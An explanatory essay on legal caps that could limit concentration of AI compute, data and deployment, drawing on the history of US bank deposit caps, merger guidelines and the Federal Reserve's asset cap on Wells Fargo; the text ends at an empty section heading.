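# Structural caps on the concentration of AI inputs, and what banking and antitrust history says about them

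## What is a structural cap, and what would it limit in AI?

A structural cap is a legal limit on how large a firm may be, how much of a market or resource it may hold, or which businesses it may combine. It applies whether or not the firm has done anything wrong. During the twentieth century, American lawmakers, regulators and courts placed such limits on banks, electricity companies, broadcasters and telephone companies, mostly because they worried that a few firms would come to control something everyone else needed. The same worry now applies to artificial intelligence (AI), because the most capable models take vast amounts of computing power, or compute, to train and run, and a few companies own the largest data centres that supply it.

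Much business regulation instead uses conduct rules, which govern how a firm behaves but don't limit its size or structure. Since 1970, for example, US law has barred banks from tying, which means making a loan conditional on the customer buying another service from the bank. The legal scholars Omarova and Steele point out in *Banking and Antitrust* that the ban applies without proof that the bank has market power. They also describe how the ban weakened as the Federal Reserve, the US central bank and a leading bank regulator, expanded Congress's list of four exempt "traditional bank products" to sixteen. Silicon Valley Bank, which failed in March 2023, routinely required its technology customers to keep their accounts with it. The Federal Reserve later judged this a lawful way to manage credit risk.

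Omarova and Steele, who want to revive structural limits on banks, read that history as erosion. A defender of the Federal Reserve could answer that a lender does learn something useful from a borrower's accounts. Either way, the result depended on an official's opinion of whether a particular practice was abusive. Under a structural cap, the regulator would only have to measure the firm, not decide whether its practices are abusive, though measuring it also involves plenty of judgement.

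### Kinds of cap

The law can state a cap as a percentage of a total (a share cap) or as a fixed quantity (an absolute cap). Under the share cap in the U.S. Code's *Title 12—Banks and Banking*, the Federal Reserve may not let a bank holding company (a company that controls a bank) buy a bank in another state if the buyer would then hold more than 10 percent of the deposits at all insured American institutions. The Federal Reserve's *Responding to widespread consumer abuses and compliance breakdowns by Wells Fargo* (2018) announced an absolute cap, which would restrict that bank's growth until its management improved. The limit was $1.95 trillion of assets, the amount Wells Fargo held at the end of 2017, according to the Oman Observer's *Fed orders Wells Fargo to halt growth over scandal* (2018).

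The Federal Reserve's limit on Wells Fargo's size is a borderline case. The Federal Reserve imposed it because of misconduct and lifted it once the bank had met its conditions (Federal Reserve, 2025). It still belongs with structural caps because it restricted the bank's total size rather than any particular practice. The limit was also an absolute cap, which in a growing industry tightens every year unless someone revises the number, whereas a firm under a share cap can grow as fast as the industry does.

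Caps also differ in the kinds of growth they restrict. The 10 percent deposit limit is a merger-only cap. It blocks acquisitions above the threshold but lets a bank pass 10 percent by attracting more depositors. A hard cap applies however a firm grows. For some years the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had one for the radio spectrum that mobile phone companies use. According to the Federal Register (1999), no licensee could hold more than 45 megahertz of the relevant spectrum in any one area, counting everything held by parties under common control. The limit was the same whether a company had won its licences directly from the government or bought a rival.

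A separation rule bans one firm from owning two kinds of business, whatever their size. The main American example, which dates from 1956, bars a company that controls a bank from owning shares in companies outside banking, with many exemptions. A company that becomes a bank holding company has two years to give up such shares, and the Federal Reserve may extend the deadline by up to three more. This forced sale or spin-off is called divestiture, and both separation rules and hard caps depend on it when a firm already owns more than the rule allows. Divestiture can be slow. When Congress brought more companies under the rule in 1970, it gave them until the end of 1980 to comply, and later allowed the Federal Reserve to extend that to the end of 1984 for some real estate.

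### What a cap counts

Every share cap needs four things besides its percentage: a numerator (what counts as the firm's holding), a denominator (the total), a definition of control and a list of exceptions. These mostly determine how much the cap restricts firms, so two caps with the same percentage can have very different effects.

The numerator of a cap can differ greatly from what its name ordinarily means. In 2010 Congress added another 10 percent limit on bank acquisitions, this time on a firm's share of the liabilities of all financial companies. Liabilities are normally what a firm owes, but section 14 of the Federal Reserve's text of the *Bank Holding Company Act of 1956* (1956) defines an American bank's liabilities as its risk-weighted assets minus its regulatory capital. Risk-weighting means that safe assets, such as government bonds, count for less than their full value. Suppose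 two banks each have $1,000 billion of assets, $100 billion of capital and $900 billion of debts. The first holds safer assets, so its risk-weighted assets are $400 billion and its statutory liabilities are $300 billion. The second has risk-weighted assets of $900 billion and statutory liabilities of $800 billion. Both owe the same amount, but the second uses up more than two and a half times as much of its allowance under the cap.

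The choice of denominator has caused longer arguments. The classic example is *U. S. v. Philadelphia Nat. Bank*, the U.S. Supreme Court's 1963 ruling on a proposed merger between two of Philadelphia's three largest banks. The banks said that large lenders from New York and elsewhere also competed for business in the city. The Court replied that small customers bank close to home, and it defined the market as the four counties around Philadelphia. It also left out savings banks, although they paid higher interest. One of the banks' own witnesses had testified that nobody in Philadelphia would cross Broad Street for an extra half of one percent. The merged bank would hold at least 30 percent of the market the Court chose, but a far smaller share of a national one. The Court conceded that its boundary was fuzzy and called it a "workable compromise" between a market so wide that the merger would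 look trivial and one so narrow that the two banks would not appear to compete.

A cap on AI compute would face the same problem. Suppose a hypothetical company has 3 million H100-equivalents, a unit that measures the computing power of different AI chips as a number of Nvidia H100 chips. If the world has 30 million, the company holds 10 percent. If the law counts only chips in the United States, where the company keeps all of its chips and the total is 15 million, it holds 20 percent. If the law counts only the newest generation, of which the company has 2 million out of 5 million, it holds 40 percent. A 25 percent cap would therefore restrict the company only under the third definition.

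A cap needs a definition of control to determine whose holdings to add together. Under the Bank Holding Company Act, one company controls another if it has 25 percent or more of any class of voting shares, or if it controls the election of most of the directors. The Federal Reserve may also find, after a hearing, that a company exercises a "controlling influence" by other means. Below 5 percent, the law presumes there is no control. A 20 percent stake may therefore amount to control or not, depending on what the regulator finds. Large stakes short of full ownership have been common in AI. *Market concentration implications of foundation models* (Vipra and Korinek, 2023) listed Microsoft among OpenAI's investors and Alphabet, Google's parent, among Anthropic's. A compute cap would have to specify whether chips that a developer rents from its investor count towards the developer's total, the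 investor's, or both.

Both 10 percent limits allow a bank above the threshold to take over a failing one, and the liabilities limit also exempts acquisitions that add only a trivial amount. The first exception makes sense because a failing bank needs a buyer within days, and the largest banks are often the ones able to pay. But it also means that the limit can stop applying in a crisis, when the biggest takeovers may be available. An AI cap would also attract requests for exceptions, perhaps for military work or the rescue of a bankrupt developer.

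### Measuring concentration

A share cap applies to one firm at a time. To measure concentration across a whole market, competition authorities generally use the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), which is the sum of the squares of each firm's percentage share. A monopoly scores 100², or 10,000. Five firms with 20 percent each score 5 × 20², or 2,000. If two of the five merge, one firm has 40 percent and three have 20 percent each, so the score rises to 1,600 + 1,200 = 2,800. The index squares the shares to give large firms extra weight.

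When firms with shares *a* and *b* merge, the index loses *a*² + *b*² and gains (*a* + *b*)², so it rises by 2*ab*. A merger of two firms with 20 percent each raises it by 800 points.

American merger law attaches consequences to such numbers. In the Philadelphia case, the Court held that a merger is presumptively illegal if it gives one firm an undue share of the market and significantly increases concentration. The merging firms can overcome that presumption with evidence clearly showing that the merger is unlikely to harm competition. The Court favored a simpler test, where Congress's purpose allowed one, because predicting a merger's effects takes complex and elusive data and businesses need to know in advance what they may do. It acknowledged that any particular figure would be arbitrary. Neither the statute nor its history mentioned a percentage, and the scholars the Court cited had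 proposed lines at 20 and 25 percent. The Court declined to name the lowest share that would be too high and said only that 30 percent was enough.

The current thresholds come from the merger guidelines that the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) issued in 2023. Under *Guideline 1* (Department of Justice), the agencies presume that a merger is illegal if it raises the HHI by more than 100 points and either leaves the market above 1,800 or gives the merged firm a share above 30 percent. The 2010 guidelines had set looser thresholds, an HHI of 2,500 and a rise of 200 points (Congressional Research Service, 2024). The 2023 guidelines returned to the HHI thresholds of 1982. After the change of administration, the FTC announced that the 2023 guidelines remained in effect, and its new chairman wrote to staff to clarify the standards for their reviews (Ferguson, 2025, *Merger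 Guidelines*).

These thresholds are strict on paper. If four firms each held 24 percent of a market and one of them bought a fifth firm that held the remaining 4 percent, the HHI would rise by 192 points to 2,512, which is enough to trigger the presumption. But the presumption is weaker than a cap because the firms can rebut it and because it doesn't apply to growth without a merger. If one of five equal firms won customers until it had 60 percent of the market and the others had 10 percent each, the HHI would double from 2,000 to 4,000 without triggering the presumption.

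### What could be capped in AI

Vipra and Korinek name compute, data and talent as the main costs of training a foundation model, a large model that developers can adapt to many tasks. A law could cap compute and data, and it could also cap the use of the finished model. Talent is a poor candidate for a cap because limiting how many researchers a company may employ would restrict the researchers as much as the company.

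Chips, and the data centres that house, power and connect them, supply the compute to train a model and then run it. With more compute, a developer can train a larger model or use more training data, and can later run more copies at once or have the model do more reasoning on each problem. The model learns from data, first from large quantities of text, images and code, and then from smaller, more specialised collections that fit it for particular jobs. Deployment means making the model available to users, which is when its capabilities affect the world. It also brings in revenue and experience of real use, both of which help a company build its next model.

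The same kinds of cap could apply to AI, though somewhat awkwardly. A share cap might bar any company from controlling more than a set percentage of the world's AI compute. An absolute cap might set a maximum number of H100-equivalents, or of users for one model. A merger-only cap would stop one cloud company from buying another but would not affect a company that ordered more chips. A separation rule could require chipmakers, cloud companies and model developers to have different owners, and require companies that already combine these businesses to divest.

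### Three dangers

People who propose such limits have different dangers in mind, and a cap suited to one may do little about another.

Market power is the ability to raise prices, restrict supply or lower quality without losing customers to a rival. Vipra and Korinek argue that the market for the most capable models tends towards natural monopoly, meaning that one firm can serve it more cheaply than several, because training costs a great deal and serving one more customer costs little. A $1 billion training run costs $10 per customer if there are 100 million customers and $1 if there are a billion, so the largest firm can undercut the rest. Their argument does not depend on their market data, which are from 2023 and long out of date. It is weaker to the extent that running a model also takes a lot of compute. They also worry that a dominant developer could extend its market power into the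 industries that build on its models.

Political power is the ability to shape or escape the decisions of government. Its milder form is regulatory capture, in which a company uses its money and expertise to bend regulation to its own interest. Omarova and Steele recall that Americans once saw the "money trust", a small circle of financiers with influence over much of the country's credit, as a threat to democracy. In the extreme form, a company, a faction within it, or a government that commandeers its systems uses AI to seize control of a state. In the past, anyone who tried this needed many soldiers and officials to cooperate, but sufficiently capable AI might do much of their work. The risk of such a seizure depends on how much capability one group commands in absolute terms, so a modest share of a very large total might be enough.

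The third danger is dependence on one point of failure, which requires no bad intent. If hospitals, banks and power companies all rely on the same model, one flaw, outage or successful attack can affect all of them at once. Vipra and Korinek treat this as a systemic risk that arises when one model, or a small set of them, spreads through the economy. An index based on company size, such as the HHI, can miss this risk. A market of twenty firms with 5 percent each has an HHI of only 500, but if all twenty sell adapted versions of the same model, their customers are all exposed to its defects.

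## Did the 10 percent cap on bank deposits keep banks small?

For most of the twentieth century, American banks grew mainly within their own states. A company that controlled a bank could buy one in another state only if that state's law allowed it, and opening branches across state lines was harder still. The Riegle-Neal Interstate Banking and Branching Efficiency Act of 1994 removed most of these barriers. It let these companies buy banks across the country, and from June 1997 regulators could approve mergers between banks in different states under the U.S. Code's *Interstate bank mergers*.

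Congress included the 10 percent limit on national deposits in the same bargain to allay fears that the biggest banks would use their new freedom to become far bigger (Tully 2023, *JPMorgan clears the First Republic wreckage*). The Federal Reserve also could not approve a purchase that would give the buyer 30 percent or more of the deposits in a state where both banks already operated.

Congress left the 30 percent limit largely to the states, but no state could relax the national limit. A state could set a lower limit of its own, as Texas did at 20 percent, provided it treated local and out-of-state banks alike. It could also set a higher one, or let its bank supervisor approve a deal above 30 percent. A legislature that wanted a particular merger could therefore raise or abolish the state's limit.

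Both limits apply only to acquisitions because Congress wrote them to bar the regulator from approving certain applications. A bank that attracts more depositors files no application, so the regulator has nothing to refuse. There was also a policy reason, since Congress was worried about mergers, and a bank that had to stop growing at 10 percent would have to turn away customers who preferred it to its rivals.

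A merger-only cap made some sense for banks. The Financial Stability Oversight Council, a committee of American financial regulators, found in its *Study & Recommendations Regarding Concentration Limits on Large Financial Companies* (2011) that the largest firms had grown mostly through mergers and acquisitions, especially after 1994. The same kind of cap would fit AI computing power less well, because the few companies with the largest data centres have grown mainly by building them and buying chips.

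### How regulators count deposits

To find a company's share of national deposits, the Federal Reserve adds up the deposits of every insured institution the company controls and divides by the national total. That total includes the deposits of all insured commercial banks, savings banks and savings associations, and of insured American branches of foreign banks. It excludes credit unions, which have a separate insurer. The deposits of an insured bank count in full, including any part of an account above the insurance limit.

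Even so, the details of how deposits are counted can matter when a bank is close to the cap. In 2007, some banks had begun using a new reporting form while others still used the old one, so the Federal Reserve needed two formulas to add up the country's deposits.

Local shares are easier to distort, because a bank can partly choose where it books its deposits. In March 2005 the mortgage lender Countrywide moved deposits from across the country to a single branch in Fort Worth, Texas, to save on state taxes. The branch was in an office park and had one teller window for ordinary customers. On paper it held $60.2 billion, or 73 percent of all deposits in the Fort Worth market. Less than $281 million of that belonged to customers with local addresses.

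When Bank of America applied to buy Countrywide, the raw figures showed the Herfindahl-Hirschman index for Fort Worth rising by 539 points to 5,962, far above the level that normally concerns regulators. Without the out-of-town deposits, it would rise by 24 points to 900. The Federal Reserve's *Order Approving the Acquisition of a Savings Association and Other Nonbanking Activities* (2008) concluded that the raw figures overstated the threat to competition. The Federal Reserve was probably right, but it had to investigate one branch closely to find out, and a legitimate tax decision had moved the measured share by more than 70 percentage points.

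### Bank of America at the limit

Bank of America was the first bank to come close to the national cap. When it bought the credit card company MBNA, the Federal Reserve calculated that the combined firm would hold 9.7 percent of deposits (Credit Union Times, 2006). Its share then fell to about 9 percent, which left room for another purchase. In 2007 it applied to buy LaSalle, a Chicago banking group, from the Dutch bank ABN AMRO.

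| Date of figures | Bank of America's position | Deposits | National share |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2007 | Before buying LaSalle | $615.4 billion | 9.01% |
| June 2007 | With LaSalle added | $674.5 billion | 9.88% |
| December 2007 | Before buying Countrywide | $711.7 billion | 10.04% |
| December 2007 | With Countrywide added | $773.4 billion | 10.91% |

The first two rows come from the Federal Reserve's *Order Approving the Acquisition of a Bank Holding Company* (2007), and the other two from its Countrywide order. National deposits were $6.828 trillion in June 2007, so the limit was $682.8 billion. After buying LaSalle, Bank of America was about $8.3 billion below the limit.

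That margin depended on the definition of control. Bank of America had recently bought non-voting shares in Countrywide that it could convert into about 15.7 percent of the voting stock. The Federal Reserve treated this as a non-controlling investment, so it counted none of Countrywide's deposits toward the cap. Those deposits totaled $61.7 billion at the end of the year, and counting even a seventh of them would have put the combined bank over the limit and blocked the LaSalle purchase.

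By December Bank of America had passed 10 percent through organic growth, which the law allowed. It could no longer buy a bank in another state unless that bank was failing. Yet in June 2008 the Federal Reserve approved its purchase of all of Countrywide, which raised its share of deposits to nearly 11 percent.

The 10 percent cap did not apply to Bank of America's purchase of Countrywide because Countrywide's deposit-taking subsidiary was a federally chartered savings bank. The cap covered the purchase of a "bank", and the Bank Holding Company Act excluded such savings banks from that term. The subsidiary's deposits still counted in the national total, and they would count toward Bank of America's share the next time it applied to buy a bank.

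The Federal Reserve still considered concentration, because the law required it to weigh the public benefits of acquiring a savings bank against possible harms, including an "undue concentration of resources". About 770 people and organisations commented or testified, and many argued that the deal would break the cap. The Federal Reserve replied that the cap did not apply and found that the benefits outweighed the harms. This reading was faithful to the statute, and it turned a fixed limit into one consideration among several. Later in 2008 the Federal Reserve used the same reasoning for Bank of America's purchase of the investment bank Merrill Lynch, which took deposits through a savings bank and an industrial loan company, another kind of lender outside the law's definition of a bank.

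The Financial Stability Oversight Council later wrote that Bank of America had exceeded the cap through purchases the cap did not cover. But the Countrywide order shows that the bank already held 10.04 percent of deposits before that deal. Organic growth had put it above the cap, and it could keep buying because the cap's definition left out some kinds of purchases.

### How Congress closed the savings-bank gap

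Congress responded in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, its main reform of financial regulation after the 2008 crisis. Section 623 replaced the narrow term "bank" with "insured depository institution", which includes savings banks and industrial loan companies with insured deposits. According to an outline of the act from the University of Cincinnati College of Law, the section amended three laws, which govern bank holding companies, companies that own savings associations, and mergers between insured institutions.

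The U.S. Code's *Regulations governing insured depository institutions* bars regulators from approving a merger between insured institutions from different states if the resulting institution would hold more than 10 percent of national deposits. The amendment to the bank holding company law matters more here, because Bank of America had bought Countrywide under that law. It now bars the Federal Reserve from letting a company with more than 10 percent of national deposits buy any insured institution in another state.

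Section 623 closed the gap, so the Federal Reserve would have to refuse the Countrywide deal today. But Congress passed it two years after the purchase and did not make Bank of America give up anything it had acquired. The limit still covers only deals that cross state lines, and it has an exception for failing institutions.

### JPMorgan and First Republic

First Republic, a large Californian bank, failed on May 1, 2023. JPMorgan Chase bought it after winning an auction run over the preceding weekend by the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits and sells failed banks. JPMorgan was already the country's largest bank and held more than 10 percent of national deposits, according to a letter to regulators from Americans for Financial Reform (2023) and other campaign groups. It could not have bought a healthy bank in another state, but it could buy First Republic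 because the U.S. Code exempts any merger involving an institution "in default or in danger of default".

The campaign groups called this a loophole for banks "in violation of the cap", but a bank that passes 10 percent by organic growth doesn't violate it. Better Markets (2024), another group that favours tighter regulation, wrote that JPMorgan had evaded the limit "again", but Congress wrote the exception into the law openly. Critics would do better to object to how wide the exception is.

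The exception to the cap applies whenever the bank for sale is failing, even if a smaller buyer is available. PNC, Citizens and Fifth Third, all much smaller than JPMorgan, reportedly bid for First Republic as well. JPMorgan won because the law requires the FDIC to choose the bid that costs its insurance fund least. JPMorgan Chase (2023) said that competitive bidding had minimised the cost to the fund, which Americans for Financial Reform put at $13 billion. A narrower exception might let a bank above the cap bid only if no bank below it made an acceptable offer. The fund would sometimes pay more to keep the largest bank from growing.

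As a second safeguard, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises nationally chartered banks such as JPMorgan's, still had to approve the purchase and consider the risk to financial stability. In its approval letter, the OCC found no increase in risk, because the deal "facilitates the orderly resolution of an insured depository institution in default". It also found that the purchase would not materially complicate JPMorgan's structure or leave customers with fewer alternative providers.

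Americans for Financial Reform disagreed. The coalition estimated that JPMorgan's bid would add 800 to 1,400 percent more risk than other reported bids, based on a score regulators use to gauge the damage a bank's failure would do.

*Playing the Blame Game*, a post on the bank regulation blog bankregblog, defended the OCC but called the letter's main finding "a bit too categorical". The FDIC had chosen JPMorgan at about one in the morning. If the OCC had refused a few hours later, the FDIC would have had to reopen the auction, turn to the second-best bidder or let First Republic open on Monday and hope for the best. The post also doubted that a bank with $3.9 trillion of assets was meaningfully harder to wind up than one with $3.7 trillion, but raised the question of whether regulators should look only at the increase.

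Regulators probably shouldn't judge a bank acquisition by how much it increases the buyer's size in percentage terms, because that test gets easier to pass as the buyer gets bigger. JPMorgan's purchase of about $186 billion of assets from First Republic increased its size by 5 percent, but the same purchase would have increased the size of a bank with $500 billion in assets by 37 percent. A cap on deposit share avoids this problem because it applies to the buyer's total share, but this purchase was exempt because First Republic had failed.

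### The limit on liabilities

Dodd-Frank also added the second 10 percent limit, the one on a firm's share of the financial sector's liabilities. This limit, in Section 622 of the act, is broader than the deposit cap. It counts borrowing other than deposits, takes account of commitments that don't appear on a firm's balance sheet, and applies to purchases of any kind of company, across state lines or within them. Under the deposit cap alone, a bank could take on riskier kinds of funding and keep buying. The Financial Stability Oversight Council thought the broader limit would reduce the incentive to use such funding, and hoped that firms near the limit would shed risk or raise capital to make room for purchases.

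The limit covers any company that owns an insured depository institution, even a retailer or carmaker with a small lending bank. An insurer or securities firm that doesn't own one is generally exempt, unless the Council has designated it for Federal Reserve supervision. For a foreign bank, only the American operations count.

A third exception covers purchases made with FDIC assistance. Like the exceptions for failing banks and trivial purchases, it requires the Federal Reserve's written consent. The word "bank" caused a problem again, this time by making the failing-bank exception too narrow. Read literally, the exception let a very large company rescue a failing commercial bank but not a failing savings association. The Council recommended extending it to all insured institutions.

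The Federal Reserve's *Concentration Limits on Large Financial Companies* (2014) put section 622 into effect more than four years after Congress passed it. Regulators now publish the total used to set the limit each year. For 2026 it is $23.848 trillion, according to Govly's *Federal Reserve System Notice* (2026), a summary of the official notice. The resulting limit is $2.38 trillion from July 2026 to June 2027, according to PolicyRisk's *New Cap Bars Banks From Topping $2.38 Trillion* (2026). A bank may pass that limit as long as it doesn't do so by buying another company, so the PolicyRisk headline is misleading.

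In 2011 the Council published a preliminary estimate of roughly $14.3 trillion for the same total at the end of 2009. The limit on the liabilities, as defined in the statute, that a firm can have and still make acquisitions has therefore risen from about $1.4 trillion to $2.4 trillion without any change in the law.

### How large the banks became

Americans for Financial Reform calculated that the four largest banks together held under 10 percent of the nation's deposits in 1995 and 36 percent in 2020. Omarova and Steele report a similar trend in assets, with the share of the five largest commercial banks rising from 28 percent in 2000 to 47 percent in 2017. The cap failed if its aim was to keep big banks from getting much bigger.

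But the cap applied to each bank separately. Four banks could hold 40 percent of deposits between them, so the 2020 figure would have been possible even if no bank had ever exceeded 10 percent. The cap was also well above any bank's share in 1994, which left plenty of room for the merger wave that the same act made possible. According to Financial Stability Oversight Council data, acquisitions later brought three firms up to the limit.

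The cap seems to have stopped the largest banks from buying each other once they were near 10 percent. If Bank of America had been free to buy another of the four largest banks in 2007, it might have ended up with far more than 11 percent of deposits. The size of this effect is uncertain because nobody can observe the mergers that banks didn't propose. Still, the cap clearly mattered to Bank of America, whose share of deposits was within about an eighth of a percentage point of the limit after it bought LaSalle.

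Recent policy has dealt with how regulators review mergers rather than with the cap. The FDIC (2025) moved to reinstate its earlier merger policy, essentially as it stood in 2008, while it worked on a new one. The two 10 percent limits are in statute, so only Congress can raise or remove them.

### The hard cap the Senate rejected

In 2010, during the debate over Dodd-Frank, the Senate voted on stricter limits proposed by Senators Sherrod Brown and Ted Kaufman. Their amendment would have barred any bank holding company from having more than 10 percent of national deposits, however it had acquired them. It would also have limited liabilities other than deposits to 2 percent of gross domestic product (GDP) for bank holding companies, then roughly $290 billion, and 3 percent for financial companies that were not banks, then roughly $430 billion. A separate provision would have required capital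 of at least 6 percent of assets.

The amendment would have forced the largest banks to shrink, which was its main attraction for supporters. They thought the government would always rescue a bank whose failure could bring down the economy, and that creditors knew this. If so, the bank could borrow cheaply and take risks at public expense. A cap that applies only to mergers would not make such a bank shrink.

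Opponents doubted that smaller banks would be safer. Lawrence Summers, then President Obama's chief economic adviser, argued that breaking up the big banks would leave each piece less diversified and more likely to fail, because it would have no profits elsewhere to cover its losses. The failure of several mid-sized banks in 2023 gives that argument some support. But the government sold one of them to JPMorgan, which made the problem of size worse.

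The Senate rejected the amendment by 61 votes to 33 in May 2010. Section 622 of the final act instead stops large firms from buying others but doesn't require any of them to shrink. Since then, the closest American banking has come to a hard cap is the asset limit that the Federal Reserve put on Wells Fargo alone in 2018.

### Arbitrary numbers and private power

The economist Robert Litan criticized the deposit caps just as they were starting to matter. In *It's Time to Let Banks (Even Big Ones) Compete* (Brookings, 2006), he argued that Congress had chosen the numbers arbitrarily and that the national cap had no basis in antitrust law or economics. He warned that banks near the limit would expand abroad or into other businesses, whether or not they were good at them. He also argued that foreign banks would have an artificial advantage in bidding for American banks, since few had many American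 deposits, and that customers would lose the benefits of competition. He wanted Congress to repeal both caps and judge bank mergers by the same standards as mergers in other industries.

The LaSalle case supports him on the antitrust point. Bank of America and LaSalle competed in five local markets in Illinois. After the merger, three would remain unconcentrated and two moderately concentrated, and the Department of Justice expected no significant harm to competition. So a deal could come very close to the national limit without much reducing customers' choice in any town. The Countrywide purchase, which later cost Bank of America heavily, also fits his prediction that banks would move into other businesses, since it made the bank the country's largest mortgage lender. But Bank of America may have wanted Countrywide anyway, and nothing in the Federal Reserve's order shows that the cap led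 it to buy the company.

Omarova and Steele reject the standard that Litan applies. They argue that American banking law is a kind of antimonopoly law, meant to do more than keep prices competitive in particular markets. Banks create most of the nation's money when they lend, and the government guarantees much of what they owe. In effect, the public lets private firms exercise a public power and shields them from the market discipline that other companies face. Limits on deposits and liabilities keep any one firm from controlling too much of that power. They complain that regulators instead try to make big banks less risky and treat size as harmless if the bank is well run, so each crisis ends with larger banks and larger public subsidies.

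On this view, the national cap addresses a danger closer to an AI company gaining political power through its control of computing power than to one raising prices. It doesn't matter that the cap would be useless for protecting borrowers in Chicago, because ordinary merger review already protects them. That review would have let the LaSalle deal through at almost any national share.

This reply does not answer Litan's complaint about the number. Omarova and Steele give a reason to limit a bank's share of the nation's money, but not a reason to set the limit at 10 percent rather than 8 or 15. Their argument also counts against the cap that Congress passed, because a bank that reaches 12 percent by opening branches has just as much power as one that gets there by buying its rivals.

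## What happens to firms held at or near a size limit?

Unlike the two 10 percent limits, the Federal Reserve's $1.95 trillion limit on Wells Fargo's assets applied to growth of any kind. It lasted from February 2018 to June 2025. It is useful evidence on hard caps because Wells Fargo, then the country's third-largest bank, was profitable and its closest rivals were free to grow.

The freeze followed a series of scandals. Employees under pressure to meet sales targets had opened millions of accounts and credit cards without customers' knowledge, and other abuses came to light in the bank's car loan and mortgage businesses. The Federal Reserve concluded that Wells Fargo had put growth first without building the systems to manage its risks, so news of serious problems did not properly reach its directors. On that view, stopping the bank's growth was an appropriate response because the bank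 had outgrown its managers' ability to control it.

### The terms of the freeze

Regulators didn't need a new law to cap Wells Fargo's assets, because Section 8(b) of the Federal Deposit Insurance Act already allows them to order a bank to stop unsafe practices and correct them. The consultant Karen Petrou explained in American Banker's *Wells Fargo's asset cap is turning 5* that regulators had often limited the growth of banks with too little capital, but had never before restricted a bank's total growth because of how it treated customers and managed itself.

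Wells Fargo consented to the Federal Reserve's *Order to Cease and Desist Issued Upon Consent* (2018). Every director signed it, and the bank gave up its right to a hearing and to judicial review, so no court decided whether weak controls are enough to justify freezing a bank's size. According to Paul, Weiss' *Implications of the Federal Reserve's Enforcement Action Against Wells Fargo* (2018), three governors voted for the order and a fourth abstained, reportedly because of an investment in the bank. One of the three was Jerome Powell, who was about to become chair.

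The Federal Reserve checked compliance using a financial report that the bank already filed every quarter. It took the bank's average assets for each of the last two quarters, and the mean of the two could not exceed the bank's total assets on December 31, 2017. If Wells Fargo averaged $1.90 trillion in the spring, for example, it could average $2.00 trillion in the summer, but it would then have to return to $1.90 trillion in the autumn. This gave the bank room for a temporary surge in deposits, but it could not comply by shrinking for just one day at the end of the quarter.

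The order gave Wells Fargo 60 days to submit plans for improving its board's oversight and its risk management. Once the Federal Reserve had accepted the plans, the bank had to carry them out and have outside experts review the results. The cap would end when the Federal Reserve was satisfied with that review and confirmed in writing that the bank had met the conditions. A second outside review would test whether the improvements lasted, but the cap could end before that review was complete.

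The first review was due by the end of September 2018. On the night of the announcement, the bank's chief executive, Tim Sloan, told analysts that the bank might satisfy the Federal Reserve by then. He later moved the forecast to early 2019, and the bank then moved it past the end of 2019. Sloan resigned in March 2019, and two weeks later the bank stopped making forecasts. The cap lasted more than seven years. The Federal Reserve (2026) ended the rest of the order in March 2026, after the second review.

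Outsiders could not tell how close Wells Fargo was to release from its cap, because regulators keep the details of such supervision confidential. David Zaring, a professor at the Wharton School, told American Banker that the process was "problematically untransparent". He also warned that poor risk management was a dangerous basis for so harsh a penalty, because a regulator could accuse almost any bank of it at any time. Greg Baer, who led a trade group for large banks, questioned how stopping Wells Fargo from opening branches made it safer. Dennis Kelleher of Better Markets instead saw the delay as a reason for regulators to consider breaking up the bank.

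Zaring's complaint is fair. A permanent cap on every large bank would avoid it, but would give managers no reason to improve.

Removing the cap was contentious too. In November 2024, Senator Elizabeth Warren wrote to the Federal Reserve about reports that Wells Fargo was seeking its removal. She pointed out that the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency had just ordered the bank to correct its controls against money laundering (Warren, 2024). The Federal Reserve lifted the cap just over six months later.

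### The pandemic exception

In the spring of 2020 the government wanted banks to lend quickly to small businesses hit by the coronavirus pandemic, but a fixed limit on Wells Fargo's assets restricted its lending. The Federal Reserve's *Amendment of Consent Order* (2020), dated April 8, let the bank exclude loans made under the Paycheck Protection Program, the main emergency scheme for small businesses, from its total. It also provided for excluding loans under a second scheme, for small and medium-sized companies, once the bank and the regulator had agreed on terms.

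The bank had to pay the fees on the excluded loans to the Treasury or to an approved charity that supported small businesses, within 45 days of the end of each quarter. The exception covered only the lending the government wanted, and the fee requirement removed much of the bank's incentive to expand that lending for profit. By contrast, the failing-bank exception to the deposit cap let JPMorgan keep First Republic's business permanently.

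Wells Fargo's other assets still counted toward the bank's size limit. International Business Times' *Wells Fargo Forced To Unload Numerous Assets During Spring* reported that the bank had to sell hundreds of millions of dollars of assets that spring to stay under the limit, while deposits were flooding into American banks.

### How Wells Fargo made room

Wells Fargo began with the customers it could most easily do without. In the first quarter of 2018 it pushed out $15 billion of deposits from other financial institutions, according to *Wells Fargo cuts deposits to meet Fed order*, an article on the trade news site Risk.net. A bank owes depositors their money but counts the cash they deposit as an asset, so turning deposits away shrinks its balance sheet. Large institutions also tend to demand higher interest than households do. Wells Fargo kept its household deposits and the accounts that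 companies use for payroll and other daily expenses.

Wells Fargo also changed its mix of assets. By April 2020 it had cut its cash and expanded its reverse repo business, which makes short-term loans secured by assets such as government bonds (*How the Fed's asset cap changed Wells Fargo*). A dollar of cash counted toward the cap as much as a dollar of risky lending, so the bank had a reason to fill its limited room with whatever earned the most, which often means taking more risk.

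The evidence that the cap made Wells Fargo riskier is weak, though the figures for 2018 fit this concern. *Constrained by Fed cap, RWA density rises at Wells Fargo* reported that total assets fell by $56 billion, or about 3 percent, to $1.89 trillion, while the bank's risk density (risk-weighted assets as a share of total assets) rose from 64.6 to 65.8 percent. Risk-weighted assets therefore fell by only about 1 percent. But that is a small change over a single year, and across the whole seven years the bank's risk density and loan growth lagged, according to *Wells Fargo's seven-year freeze sees rivals surge ahead*.

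Wells Fargo also sold whole businesses, including a $10 billion student loan portfolio and an asset management division that sold for $2.1 billion. Charlie Scharf, who became chief executive in October 2019, said the sales reflected a long-term view of what the bank should be and that any help with the cap was a bonus. The bank may well have sold them for both reasons.

At times the Fed's asset cap hardly restricted Wells Fargo. More than five years into the freeze, CEO Charles Scharf said that the cap was "not a material limitation" because of trends in deposits and loan demand, but that it had been one before and would be again (Bloomberg's *Wells Fargo CEO Says Fed Asset Cap Will Cause Pain, Eventually*).

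Even when Wells Fargo was near its asset cap, it could expand one business by shrinking another. While under the cap, it launched new credit cards and built up its investment bank. Rohit Chopra, the head of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, complained that such projects had delayed the reforms regulators required of the bank. An AI company at a limit on compute could make similar trade-offs, for instance by restricting its free chatbot and using the chips to train a more capable model.

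### Where the growth went

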